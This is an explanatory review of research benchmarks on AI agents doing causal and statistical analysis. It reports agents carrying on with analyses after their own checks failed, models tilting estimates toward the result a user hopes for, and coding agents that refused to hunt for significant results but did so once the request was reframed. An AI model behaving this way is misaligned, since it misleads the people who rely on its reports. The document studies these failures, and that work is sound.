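Irrigation increases soil loss by 3 tonnes on permeable soil, but an analyst who can't see the first column won't find this by comparing fields. Irrigated fields lose 5 tonnes on average and the others lose 4.7, so irrigation seems almost harmless. Adjusting for the subsidy, the only other recorded variable, makes the error worse. Among fields with a large subsidy, the irrigated ones lose 5 tonnes and the others 6, so irrigation seems to protect the soil. This is because the only unirrigated fields in that group are impermeable, and impermeable fields erode more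 anyway. Recording the soil type would solve the problem if farmers had irrigated at least some impermeable fields.

### What the subsidy can and cannot supply

The subsidy is still useful, because it can serve as an instrument. An instrument is a variable that changes the treatment, affects the outcome only through the treatment, and is unrelated to the hidden confounder. Fields with a large subsidy lose 5.5 tonnes on average and those with a small one lose 4. The larger subsidy also raises the share of irrigated fields from 0 to 50%. Since only those extra irrigated fields can explain the difference in erosion, the effect on each of them is

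(5.5 − 4) / (0.5 − 0) = 3 tonnes

This calculation also assumes that a larger subsidy never makes a farmer stop irrigating. The result is called a local average treatment effect because it applies only to the fields where the subsidy changed the farmer's decision, which in this example are the permeable fields.

The average effect across all fields is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × d, where d is the effect irrigation would have on impermeable soil. The data contain no irrigated impermeable field, so they are compatible with any value of d. The average would be 3 tonnes if d were 3, and 6 tonnes if d were 9.

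An analyst can get a single number by assuming that irrigation has the same effect on every field, but can't check this from the table. Under the weaker assumption that erosion always lies between 0 and 20 tonnes, d must lie between −6 and 14, and the average effect between −1.5 and 8.5. The analyst can therefore report the effect on one group, a wide range for all fields, or a single number that depends on an untested assumption.

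### Invented stories and noisy stand-ins

Leban and colleagues create such problems from a randomly drawn causal graph. A language model gives the variables realistic names and writes a story about them, and language models then check both against the graph. A structural causal model generates the data. The agent receives the story and the data table and can run code, but has no internet access.

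For some variables, most rows of the table contain only noisy stand-ins, such as several imperfect measurements of the same quantity. The agent sees the true values in 4% to 15% of the rows and can use them to work out how the stand-ins relate to the real variable. The stand-ins make an effect harder to estimate but never change whether it is identifiable. Soil permeability is different because the table has neither measurements nor true values for it.

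If an effect is not identifiable, the agent gets credit only for abstaining. Abstaining on an identifiable effect counts as a failure. The answer format includes an option to abstain, so the test is closer to prompted detection than an ordinary request for an estimate would be.

Twelve models took a "realistic" exam of 100 tasks and a hard exam of 200, three times each. They rarely misunderstood the stories. When asked to draw the causal graph on the realistic exam, they drew it exactly right in 606 of 612 attempts, and three of the six failures were safety refusals. Most mistakes about identifiability therefore came after the model had recognised the hidden confounder.

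### Missed and needless abstentions

On the realistic exam, 34 tasks required either abstention or a short answer such as yes or no. GPT-6 Astra passed 96% of them. Ten of the other eleven models passed 67% to 81%, and Gemma 4 26B passed 59%. Safety refusals lowered Claude Fable 5.1's score to 69%. Because 16 of the 34 tasks required abstention, a model that never abstained but answered all the others correctly would have scored 53%. Several models scored not far above that.

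An agent can err by giving an estimate when none is justified or by abstaining when the data support one. The next table converts the published percentages for nine of the models into average numbers of tasks per run.

| Model | Realistic: missed abstentions (of 16) | Realistic: needless abstentions | Hard: missed abstentions (of 56) | Hard: needless abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
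| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 | 0 | 20 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 0 | 28 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| GLM 5.3 | 9 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 10 | 0 | 28 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 11 | 1 | 31 | 14 |

The models failed to abstain far more often on the realistic exam. Across both exams, 94% of these failures occurred in stories that contained an instrument or a similar variable. The models apparently took into account that instruments help with hidden confounders, but not the limits of what an instrument can show.

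Needless abstentions came mainly in stories with a front-door structure, where an effect can be estimated despite a hidden confounder. For example, suppose skilled farmers use more fertiliser and also get better harvests for other reasons, but nobody recorded skill. If fertiliser works only by raising soil nitrogen, and skill doesn't affect nitrogen in any other way, the analyst can still estimate fertiliser's effect. They first measure how much fertiliser raises nitrogen, then compare farmers who use the same amount of fertiliser to measure how much nitrogen raises the harvest. If fertiliser adds 10 units of nitrogen and each unit adds 0.2 tonnes to the harvest, the effect is 2 tonnes.

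Many agents noticed the hidden confounder in such stories and abstained. The average pass rate on the hard exam's 30 front-door tasks was only 41%, but this exaggerates the problem because it counts every needless abstention as a failure and leaves out numerical estimates, which are scored separately. The tasks are still valuable because they prevent a model from doing well by abstaining whenever a story mentions something unmeasured. GPT-6 Astra handled both kinds of story well.

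### Six answers to the irrigation question

One task asked which variables an analyst must not adjust for when estimating the average effect of irrigation. The agent could also answer that the effect is not identifiable, which is correct, or that no adjustment works but the effect is identifiable in another way. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the correct answer in all three runs, while seven models said each time that the effect was identifiable in another way.

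Leban and colleagues examined how six of the models reached their answers. Gemini first called the subsidy a valid instrument, then noted that an instrument gives only a range for the average effect. GPT-5.5 gave the correct answer immediately. Claude Opus 4.8 assumed that the effects were linear and additive, which the story does not state. Qwen 3.6 35B checked the conditions for a valid instrument and concluded that the average effect was identifiable, without considering that the instrument might show the effect on only some fields. Gemma asserted that the instrument was enough to identify the average effect.

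Kimi K2.6 worked out that the instrument might show only the local effect, but it abandoned this correct reasoning and gave the wrong answer because the task resembled a textbook exercise. It guessed that the question came from a course or dataset with a simpler expected answer, and wrote that "the problem might not be that nuanced".

Opus's answer is easier to defend. Economists often assume a constant effect, and under that assumption the instrument would be enough to estimate it. Its mistake was to treat the assumption as given in the story. The benchmark also gives no credit for a range, although a range might be more useful to a farmer than no answer. Leban and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring tests whether an agent adopts one standard of identification and doesn't reward every defensible analysis.

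### Fresh scenes and swapped stories

Since the generator can produce new exams at any time, a model can't pass by memorising answers. But it might still rely on causal relationships learned in training, because the generator seeds the stories with pairs of variables from CauseNet, a collection of causal claims found on the web.

To test for this, Leban and colleagues wrote four stories for each of ten problems, keeping the numbers and the causal graph the same. Kimi K2.6's score varied substantially between stories for one problem, and Qwen's for three. Both models were affected by a problem with a front-door structure, and they abstained on the same two of its stories. In another problem, Qwen correctly said three times that an effect was not identifiable but changed its answer when the hidden confounder was rainfall. That story mentioned rain gauges and satellite estimates, and Qwen decided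 that these were enough to correct for the true rainfall. A known method uses such measurements, but it needs further assumptions that Qwen never checked.

The test covers only two models, neither of them GPT-6 Astra, with one attempt per story. Swapping stories also can't show whether a model has learned a general rule. The average effect is never identifiable in the benchmark's simple instrument problems, so a model that always abstained on them would be right every time. That would apply the benchmark's standard correctly, but it wouldn't show that the model could work out an unfamiliar case.

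### A correct decision with an overconfident estimate

The hard exam has more complicated graphs and noisier stand-ins. GPT-6 Astra again had the highest pass rate, at 90%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 85% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 84%. But Astra came fourth in the overall ranking, which also counts numerical answers. GLM 5.3 came first despite a pass rate of 73%, because its estimates and intervals were better.

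No model was good at stating how uncertain its estimates were. Across both exams, the models' 95% intervals for causal effects contained the true value only 39% of the time. This rate was 79% with accurate measurements and 29% with the noisiest. In 72% of the misses, the estimate was fairly close to the truth but the interval was too narrow. An agent can therefore be right that the data support an estimate and still mislead its user about how precise that estimate is.

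### Naming a design and specifying it

Generated stories state which variables affect which, whereas a real analyst often has to work this out from column descriptions. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) tests this with 174 questions about 139 datasets, taken from 73 political science papers and three textbooks. The agent has to describe a research design and then estimate the effect. The two parts are scored separately, which matters because an agent can get close to the published number with an invalid design, or choose a valid design and make a coding mistake.

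GPT-5.3 named the right strategy for 81% of the questions but specified every part of it correctly for only 38%. The benchmark covers four main designs. Difference-in-differences compares how an outcome changes over time in treated and untreated groups. Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and below a threshold, such as candidates who barely won or lost an election. The third design uses an instrument, and the fourth adjusts for recorded confounders.

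| Design | Questions | Strategy named correctly | Fully specified | Median error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 67 | 94% | 60% | 10% |
| Regression discontinuity | 44 | 95% | 11% | 21% |
| Instrument | 22 | 86% | 36% | 50% |
| Adjustment for recorded confounders | 40 | 40% | 30% | 4% |

Some of the gap comes from mismatched labels. In 28 of the 44 regression discontinuity questions, the model called the result a local average treatment effect, while the reference answer called it a conditional one. Economists often describe an effect at a threshold as local, so this is a minor fault if the analysis is right. Seven other answers had a similar mismatch. Accepting these labels would raise the share of fully correct designs to at most 58%, and only if none of the 35 answers had another error.

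In more serious errors, the model left out necessary control variables in 42 cases and included harmful ones in 10. One study estimated how having more sisters affects men's views on gender roles. It used the sex of the next-younger sibling as an instrument because it is close to random. GPT-5.3 named the treatment and the outcome correctly but left out the instrument and proposed an ordinary adjustment.

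The low score for naming adjustment designs comes almost entirely from one mistake. In 24 questions about home visits to infants, the model treated the data as coming from a randomised trial. Sawarni and colleagues suggest that the word "assignment" in the questions caused the mistake. The model may instead have recognised the data, which derive from the Infant Health and Development Program. That program was a randomised trial, but statisticians later removed a non-random part of the treated group to create a problem that requires adjustment. Without these 24 questions, the model named the right strategy 94% of the time and specified it fully 44% of the time, so the gap between naming and specifying becomes wider.

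The final estimates fell within the reference study's 95% interval in 83% of cases, more than twice the share of cases with a fully correct design. Checking only the estimates would therefore have missed most of the design errors.

### Defaulting to ordinary regression

*CauSciBench* (Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026) found a similar weakness in older models. It has more than 300 questions from published research, textbooks and simulations. The models, especially smaller ones, often defaulted to ordinary least squares, the standard method of fitting a line to data. This method can adjust for recorded confounders but not for a hidden one. In the irrigation example, a regression of erosion on irrigation and the subsidy would suggest that irrigation reduces erosion.

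GPT-5-mini averaged 54 out of 100 for its choice of method on published research, compared with 82 on both textbook and simulated data. Memorisation of textbook examples from training data probably doesn't explain this gap, because the model did just as well on simulations it could not have seen. Acharya and colleagues point to the larger number of variables, messier data and more complex designs in real studies. Across four OpenAI models, accuracy on published research was 93% to 95% for identifying the outcome but only 49% to 55% for choosing control variables.

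### What published studies add and lose

Published studies are better than invented stories for testing whether an agent can find a study design in a messy dataset. *InterveneBench* (2026) goes further by giving models real policy changes without a ready-made dataset, so they have to plan the study themselves. But a model may have read the paper containing the answer. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) found that GPT-4 could complete well-known causal graphs almost perfectly after seeing only part of them. GPT-5.3's failure to find the sibling instrument suggests that models don't always benefit from such exposure, but a high score from a newer model would be hard to interpret.

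Benchmarks built from published studies also rarely test abstention, because researchers seldom publish a paper about an effect they could not estimate. Leban and colleagues found that 99.6% of the cases in the real-study collections they used were identifiable, so they had to add unidentifiable ones.

Benchmarks based on real studies also apply a different standard to instruments. One question from Acharya and colleagues asks, "What is the effect of education on earnings?" The reference answer, 0.132, comes from a study that used living near a college as an instrument for years of schooling. Without further assumptions, this is the effect only on people whose schooling depended on living near a college. Under CausalDS's rules, an agent asked for the average effect on everyone should abstain. Sawarni and colleagues avoid this conflict in a question about voting habits by asking only about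 people whose turnout changed because of a mailing. An agent that gave the estimate and said whom it applied to would be more useful than one that gave only the number or abstained.

Test makers could use real data to test whether agents abstain by removing the information that makes an effect identifiable. In the earnings data, they could delete the column on nearby colleges and say in the description that nobody measured ability, which affects both schooling and pay. An agent that still reported 0.132 would probably be repeating the published result, and one that ran an ordinary regression would have missed the hidden confounder.

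## Analyses that continue after a failed check

An agent can describe a problem correctly and then carry on as if it had found nothing. Zhang and Li saw this when they deleted the gene PECAM1 from a dataset and asked an agent which gene identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels. The agent wrote that PECAM1 was missing from the data, then chose it anyway as "the only option left". The benchmark marked the answer as correct. Across the experiment, the Claude agents managed all three parts of the test in only 41% of cases: answering correctly, reacting when the evidence was removed, and following it when it was reversed.

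*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern from more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific fields. In 68% of the records they analysed, the agent gathered a result and went on without using it. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, all since replaced, and a language model labelled the records. An unused result is not always a mistake. The rate was highest, at 82%, in routine workflows, where many results may only confirm that the last step worked. A fairer test needs results that ought to change what the agent does next.

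### When a gauge is good enough

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is such a test, built from industrial quality control. It is named after the stages of a standard improvement method: define, measure, analyse, improve and control. Its 97 tasks are based on 15 cases, such as coating thickness and solder defects, and eight of the cases follow real projects. In each task, diagnostic checks determine which analyses are valid.

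Suppose a factory wants to know whether its shafts have the right diameter. It must first test the gauge by measuring the same shafts repeatedly. Peng and colleagues let the analysis continue only if the gauge meets two conditions:

measurement error / total variation in the study ≤ 0.30, and distinguishable categories ≥ 5

The number of categories is roughly how many size groups the gauge can distinguish. The usual formula is 1.41 times the true variation between shafts, divided by the measurement error. If the readings have a standard deviation of 10 micrometres and the error is e, the true variation is √(100 − e²).

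| Measurement error | Share of total variation | Distinguishable categories | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 µm | 20% | 6.9 | continue |
| 2.9 µm | 29% | 4.7 | stop |
| 4.0 µm | 40% | 3.2 | stop |

The second gauge meets the first condition but not the second, so an agent has to check both. If a gauge fails either condition, the factory should improve it before drawing conclusions about the shafts.

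Peng and colleagues generated several datasets for each case, so that the check at each of 40 decision points passes in some and fails in others. Each case's instructions stay the same across its datasets, so an agent that always continues or always stops will be wrong on some of them.

The agent requests data in batches, runs its own code, and submits a log of its analyses with a written report. The standard instructions don't specify any checks or thresholds. In 40 of the 49 tasks where the agent should stop or change course, it can still run the forbidden analysis. If it does, the benchmark counts an error even when the agent disavows the result in its report.

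### Right diagnosis, wrong next step

At the paired decision points, 13 models chose correctly 92% of the time (95% interval 86% to 97%) when they should have continued, but only 19% of the time (95% interval 8% to 30%) when they should have stopped or changed course. No model, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, scored above 25% on the second kind of decision.

The agents made 548 errors of the second kind. Their logs show how far each had got with the diagnosis:

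| Diagnostic result in the agent's log | Errors |
|---|---|
| Correct value | 201 |
| Wrong value | 111 |
| Value that implied continuing | 101 |
| No diagnostic computed | 82 |
| Value not reported | 51 |
| Value that the benchmark could not verify | 2 |

In 174 of the 201 errors where the agent had a correct diagnostic value, the diagnostic appears in the log before the forbidden analysis. These are the clearest cases of detecting a problem without acting on it, and they make up about a third of all errors. Most of the other errors involved a missing or faulty diagnosis. Agents with a correct value made the right decision in only 71 of 272 cases (26%), compared with 14% of the remaining cases.

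Even the 174 cases don't prove that an agent read the diagnostic before deciding to continue. A single program can run both the check and the forbidden analysis, and the agent writes the log itself. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to know why the agents continued.

The agents did worst when they should have switched to a different analysis. In 18 tasks, a control chart shows that a process is unstable, and the agent should look for the cause. In 216 of 234 attempts, the agents instead went on to compute how well the process could stay within its limits, although that calculation assumes a stable process. They completed the correct route only six times. However, the agents didn't always continue when a check gave them a choice. At two decision points, an experiment tests whether an improvement worked. When it had, the agents often went back and ran an unnecessary analysis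 of the earlier stage.

Research in other settings also distinguishes what agents know from how they act. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) concludes from simple grid worlds that some failures arise when agents turn information they already have into an action. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compares models' judgments about whether a task needs a tool with whether they then use one. For one version of Qwen3, correct judgments followed by wrong actions were 43 percentage points more common than wrong judgments followed by correct actions. For the version trained to reason before answering, the difference was only 2 points. However, deciding to call a tool is simpler than abandoning an analysis, and recent models with their default reasoning settings still showed a large gap in DMAIC-Bench.

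### An inspection that failed twice

In one case, factory inspectors accept or reject circuit boards by eye, and the factory must keep rejects at or below 2%. To check the inspectors, the factory has three of them judge the same 20 boards twice and compares their answers with a key. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The benchmark requires a kappa of at least 0.60 from every inspector.

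In three versions of the case, the inspectors fail, so the factory rewrites its criteria and retests the inspectors. In two of these, the lowest kappa rises to about 0.94 and the project can continue. In the third, it reaches only 0.55 and the project should stop, because the rejection records depend on unreliable judgments.

GPT-6 Astra proceeded correctly in a version where the second test succeeded. In the version where the second test failed, it wrote that the new criteria had not produced a reliable measurement system, but analysed the production records anyway. It calculated a reject share of 1.25%, which appears to meet the 2% requirement. All 13 models computed both kappa values correctly in that version and then analysed the production records.

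But Astra advised the factory not to close the project or certify its reject rate, and it labelled the later figures as descriptive. A manager who followed that advice would have made the right decision. The instructions had also asked whether the reject share was steady and how it compared with the requirement, so the agent was partly answering the question. The benchmark's score makes the error look much more serious than it was.

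### Does it matter if the report withholds the number?

Peng and colleagues asked three certified quality-control experts to judge whether analyses that continued after a failed check affected the reports. The experts reviewed 40 decisions where the agent should have stopped or changed course, drawn from 11 of the models, and 20 where it should have continued. After weighting the sample to match all such decisions, the researchers estimated that reports acted on invalid evidence, by stating a forbidden conclusion or recommending a forbidden action, at 47% of the stopping points that agents reached (interval 31% to 61%).

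The benchmark had marked the agent wrong for failing to stop or change course in 32 of the 40 sampled decisions. In 17 of these, the agent's report used the invalid result. In the other 15, the agent withheld that result or used an alternative that the experts accepted, so the objection that an unused number is harmless is right in nearly half of the 32 cases.

The gap between stopping and continuing is also smaller when experts judge the reports. Under the benchmark's strict rule, agents in this sample are correct 17% of the time when they should stop and 90% when they should continue. Under the experts' judgment, the figures are 50% and 75%. The gap falls from 73 points to 25, partly because the experts also found unsupported claims in 30% of the reports where continuing was right. The remaining gap is still unlikely to be due to chance, since its interval is 6 to 42 points.

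An agent can attach a warning to a number, then omit the warning when it uses the number later in the same report. One agent calculated a performance index of 0.60 and cautioned that the process was too unstable to treat as a single process. Its summary then presented 0.60 as the process's long-term performance. Another computed an index of 2.25 while doubts about the gauge remained, then made that value a target for future production. A third repeated its index with its limitations, so reuse doesn't always cause harm. In an exploratory review done with an AI tool, 25 of 30 reports that contained such a calculation used the result again in another section.

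The strict score therefore measures whether an agent refrains from an invalid analysis. The expert estimate better indicates how often a reader would be misled, although it comes from only 40 decisions. Peng and colleagues tried to replace the experts with three language models, but the models' estimates ranged from 30% to 72% on a sample where the experts' unweighted figure was 45%.

The benchmark's rules may also be stricter than ordinary practice. In a private collection of 155 improvement projects, only 16 of 63 gauge studies applied the rule about distinguishable categories. No person has attempted the 97 tasks, so human analysts might also continue more often than the rules allow. Still, the experts agreed with the benchmark on 39 of the 40 decisions that called for stopping or changing course. The one disagreement was over a gauge with 4.82 categories, just short of five.

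### Giving an agent permission to stop

Agents may continue because they predict that an unfinished analysis will be scored lower. Peng and colleagues tested this by adding a paragraph telling agents that a project that stops at a failed check is complete, and that continuing earns no credit. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 23% to 79% on decisions where it should stop or change course, but fell from 82% to 67% on decisions where it should continue. Because the tasks contain only 52 decisions of the first kind and 248 of the second, Astra gained about 29 correct decisions and lost about 38. Whether the added paragraph helps overall depends on how often checks fail and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

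Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 17% to 44% on stopping decisions and stayed at 81% on continuing decisions. DeepSeek V4 Pro stayed at 23% on stopping decisions. Every model except Astra remained below 50% on stopping decisions, so a tendency to avoid leaving work unfinished can't explain all the errors. The paragraph also gave the models a hint that a check might fail, which makes any later success closer to prompted detection.

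Peng and colleagues then used 32 paired tasks to test the models that had changed most and least, with three attempts per task for each instruction. One new instruction stated the rules themselves, for example that a measurement system must be acceptable before anyone interprets its data. Another added a service that reported to the agent whether its declared values passed each check.

| Instruction | Astra: should stop or change course | Astra: should continue | DeepSeek: should stop or change course | DeepSeek: should continue |
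|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21% | 81% | 19% | 78% |
| Permission to stop | 70% | 70% | 19% | 79% |
| Permission, reworded | 70% | 73% | 28% | 82% |
| Rules stated | 33% | 40% | 44% | 77% |
| Rules and automatic feedback | 47% | 50% | 49% | 81% |

DeepSeek improved when it received the rules, which suggests it had not known them or had not seen how they applied. Astra became much worse at continuing. The stated rules contained no numbers, so Astra may have been applying stricter thresholds than the benchmark's. The industry standard treats measurement error between 10% and 30% as conditionally acceptable, but the benchmark always counts it as a pass. Stricter thresholds would also explain why Astra did somewhat better with the automatic feedback, which used the benchmark's thresholds.

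### Laboratory batches and ancestry

Most checks in the industrial tasks concern measurement quality and stability. Peng and colleagues also wrote 16 biological tasks, several of which directly concern confounding. Eight are about gene expression (how active genes are), and eight are genetic association studies, which look for gene variants that are more common in people with a disease.

In the gene-expression tasks, the possible confounder is the laboratory batch. If one batch contains all the treated samples and another all the untreated ones, the analyst can't separate the effect of the treatment from differences between the batches. If both batches contain both kinds, the analyst can adjust for batch. In one task, the problem appears only after quality control. Suppose the first batch has four treated and two untreated samples, and the second has two treated and four untreated. If the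 two untreated samples in the first batch and the two treated ones in the second fail quality control, each batch is left with only one kind, and the analyst can no longer adjust for batch. The three models tested, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, correctly stopped in all nine attempts at this task. This is good evidence that they checked the usable samples rather than relying only on the planned design.

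Ancestry plays the same role in the association studies. A variant that is common in one population will seem linked to a disease if that population is overrepresented among the patients. In the tasks with overlapping ancestries, a scan that ignores ancestry flags at least six variants, while one that adjusts for it flags at most one. If the patients and the healthy participants have entirely separate ancestries, adjustment can't solve the problem and the agent should stop. In one task, the largest genetic difference in the data separates recruitment sites, which is harmless there, and only the second largest separates the ancestries. The models stopped correctly in seven of nine attempts.

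Across all the biological tasks, the models stopped in 62 of the 72 cases where they should have (86%). In nine of the ten errors, the agent had computed a diagnostic showing that it should stop. The same models scored only 22% to 25% on the industrial tasks, but the biological instructions stated each rule and what would follow if it failed, so the biological tasks tested prompted detection.

Peng and colleagues then gave the models the thresholds without stating the consequences, once per task. The models still made all 12 stopping decisions correctly in the gene-expression tasks, but in the association tasks where separate ancestries made the comparison invalid, they went from four correct decisions out of six to none. They apparently did not work out what the numerical rule meant for the study. The difference may not come from ancestry being harder to understand than batches, because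 the gene-expression tasks also locked some data until the agent declared the result of a check, and the association tasks did not.

### Training on the result of the analysis

In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) describe the same gap in statistical testing and try to reduce it through training. In their opening example, GPT-5.4 has to test whether the number of mutations in a tumour is related to tumour purity, the share of cancer cells in the sample. It identifies a few extreme values but runs an ordinary linear regression anyway, and those values produce a highly significant result. A rank-based test finds no significant association, because it uses only the order of the values and not how far apart they are.

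P-Bench has 425 questions based on economics papers, cancer studies and medical teaching material. The agent receives a question and a dataset and must choose a test, calculate a p-value and state a conclusion. The traps include outliers, observations whose spread varies across the data, and clustered observations. For example, treating 20 measurements from each of 10 patients as if they came from 200 patients usually makes the evidence look too strong.

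To train Fisher-R1, Miao and colleagues generated 8,642 artificial tasks from simulations, each with an appropriate test and a known p-value. Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through a sample of them, checking the assumptions of a test before using it. The researchers kept 3,851 of these analyses and trained two small Qwen models to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the models tried tasks themselves and received a reward for good results. If p is the agent's p-value and p* the correct one, the reward for a properly formatted answer is

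0.9 × exp(−|z(p) − z(p*)|) + 0.1 × (1 if the conclusion is correct, otherwise 0)

Here z converts a p-value to a scale on which stronger evidence gives a higher number, capped at 5. In one artificial task, the correct test gives p = 0.018 and receives the full reward of 1. An unsuitable test gives p = 0.071, which leads to the wrong conclusion, and receives about 0.52. Noting that the data are skewed adds nothing to the reward unless the agent also changes the calculation.

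The table shows average accuracy in a single attempt. "Accurate p-value" means the conclusion was correct and the p-value was within 0.5 of the reference on the z scale.

| Model | Easy: correct conclusion | Easy: accurate p-value | Hard: correct conclusion | Hard: accurate p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B before training | 61.4% | 36.3% | 37.5% | 13.2% |
| Fisher-R1 7B | 87.0% | 65.7% | 63.4% | 30.6% |
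| Qwen 14B before training | 78.5% | 41.4% | 51.5% | 23.7% |
| Fisher-R1 14B | 87.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |

Training brought two small models roughly level with GPT-5.4, a much stronger general model. But Fisher-R1 gave an accurate p-value for only about a third of the hard questions, and random guessing would get half of the conclusions right.

Much of the improvement came from completing the work more often. In one run of all 425 questions, the smaller model's operational failures fell from 185 before training to 36 afterwards. Among the questions without an operational failure, the share where it chose the wrong method also fell, from 21% to 7%.

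Accuracy rose by 11 percentage points on deliberately damaged data (from 12% to 23%) and by 23 points on clean data (from 34% to 57%). The gain on damaged data may be smaller partly because only 60 of the artificial tasks contained such data. Miao and colleagues marked those tasks against reference answers that, for missing values, could come from deleting the incomplete rows. This is wrong in cases like the income survey, and an agent trained this way might learn to delete such rows without asking why the values are missing.

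P-Bench also treats one reference analysis as correct, although other methods may be defensible. In a question about seriously ill patients, the reference analysis uses 5,732 of 9,105 patients after filtering and handling missing data. An agent that made different reasonable choices could get a different p-value and lose credit. Every question requires a test and a conclusion, so the training rewards agents for switching to a better method but never for stopping when no valid test is available.

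## Agents in clinical, social and laboratory research

Most research questions have no written rule for passing or failing an answer. One way to test an agent on such questions is to give it the data behind a published study and compare its analysis with the original. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), a team in London did this with records of 7,802 eyes treated at Moorfields Eye Hospital for a disease that damages central vision. The original study estimated how long eyes took to reach good vision (at least 70 letters on an eye chart), how long they kept it, and how long they took to decline to 35 letters or fewer.

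The team ran the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in 27 separate sessions. In nine it proposed research questions, in nine it wrote and carried out a plan for given aims, and in nine it carried out a plan the team supplied. Each set of nine covered three versions of the product, from an ordinary chat to a largely autonomous agent.

### Good plans and unreliable code

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Proposing questions | 18 questions, rated 4.2 out of 5 for importance and 3.0 for novelty |
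| Writing a plan | all nine plans chose suitable statistical methods |
| Estimating the median time to each outcome | almost identical in all 17 completed analyses |
| Selecting eyes for the first outcome | correct in 2 of 9 runs with the agent's own plan and 7 of 8 with a supplied plan |
| Copying numbers into the text | accurate in nearly every run |
| Interpreting the results | 8 of 17 summaries fully satisfactory, 7 with minor faults, 2 with serious ones |

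A good plan did not guarantee good code. The worst analyses came from the two best plans, and the least specific plan still led to a correct selection of eyes.

The most common selection mistake, which occurred in seven runs, was using a strict inequality at a boundary (such as "less than" instead of "less than or equal to"). These runs analysed 5,794 eyes instead of the original 5,978, which hardly changed the main estimate. The original hazard ratio was 1.43 per five letters, meaning that at any given time an eye that started with five more letters was 43% more likely to reach good vision. Most of the seven runs gave 1.075 per letter, or 1.44 per five letters. But the mistake occurred in all six runs of two product versions, so repeating the analysis would not have exposed it.

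The agent did better at anticipating selection effects in its plans. All nine plans proposed a landmark analysis for the second outcome, which starts follow-up at the same fixed point for everyone. This avoids crediting a group with time that its members had to get through before they could join it. Nobody had mentioned the problem, but the method is standard, and the agent could have recommended it because it recognized a textbook case.

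The agent handled control variables worse. The supplied plan excluded the number of injections from the regression and gave the reason. This number grows during follow-up, so adjusting for it resembles adjusting for blood pressure measured after treatment. All eight completed runs included it anyway. In four runs the hazard ratio fell to between 1.22 and 1.26, and in the other four it stayed at about 1.43. The paper is not entirely consistent here, because a note to its results table describes the injection count as a required variable that the agent should have allowed to change over time.

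Two summaries warned that doctors' reasons for choosing a drug could confound comparisons between drugs. Another reported that one drug, aflibercept, was better for reaching good vision, although the original study had found no difference. This study of agents gives little evidence about how well they detect missing values, because the original researchers had already cleaned the data by hand.

The agent's mistakes came from its own calculations. In separate sessions, the same model could state the published figures of 5,978 eyes and 1.43, but its reports gave the different numbers its code had produced. In the gene experiment, however, agents often kept the answer they knew when the data contradicted it.

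### When the user wants a particular result

Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, distinguish an analyst's intelligence, the ability to reach the correct conclusion from the data, from its integrity, the tendency to keep that conclusion when someone hopes for a different one. To measure both, they simulated five years of prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which merged. After a delay, the mergers raised prices by 7% to 10% in three of six departments and had no effect in the others. A sound analysis that pools all departments and months finds an increase of about 2%.

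Fourteen models used code to analyse the data in response to one of three requests. The neutral request asked whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. The other two began "I want to show that" and asked for evidence, one that prices rose and the other that they did not. GPT-5.2 extracted the conclusions from 2,160 responses, half of which concerned the same data relabelled as shop revenue. A research assistant independently coded 46 responses and agreed closely with GPT-5.2.

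Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 were among the most accurate models when the request was neutral. When the user wanted to show no increase, their estimates fell sharply towards zero. Requests to show an increase generally raised the better models' estimates.

Allen and Peterson conclude that intelligence and integrity trade off, but the way they measure integrity may exaggerate this. For each department, they calculate

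(neutral estimate − estimate under pressure) / neutral estimate

and average the results. If a model's estimate for cardiology falls from 8% to 6%, it scores 0.25. If its estimate for an unaffected department falls from 0.2% to zero, it scores 1, although the change is trivial. An accurate model has neutral estimates near zero in the three unaffected departments, so tiny changes there can make it look easily swayed. The shift in the overall estimates doesn't depend on this formula, so the effect of pressure is better established than the claim that it grows with ability.

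Asking a model for a particular slant does not always change its conclusion. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, gave a model written summaries of results and collected 480 interpretations. When they told it to be brutally critical, it cast unwarranted doubt on a genuine effect in 97% of responses. When they told it to look for any positive signal in a study too small to settle the question, it misdescribed the result every time, but mostly by calling it a credible finding of no effect, which was not what the user wanted. When the apparent effect came from a confounder, the model made the same factual claim in all 120 responses. But that summary already stated that the effect had failed a check for the confounder, so the model had only to report the problem, not find it.

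Rewording a request can also get an agent to do what it would otherwise refuse. Balani and Panda describe an experiment by Asher and colleagues in which two coding agents analysed published datasets with little or no effect. The agents refused direct requests for significant results, but searched through many specifications when the search was presented as a way of reporting uncertainty.

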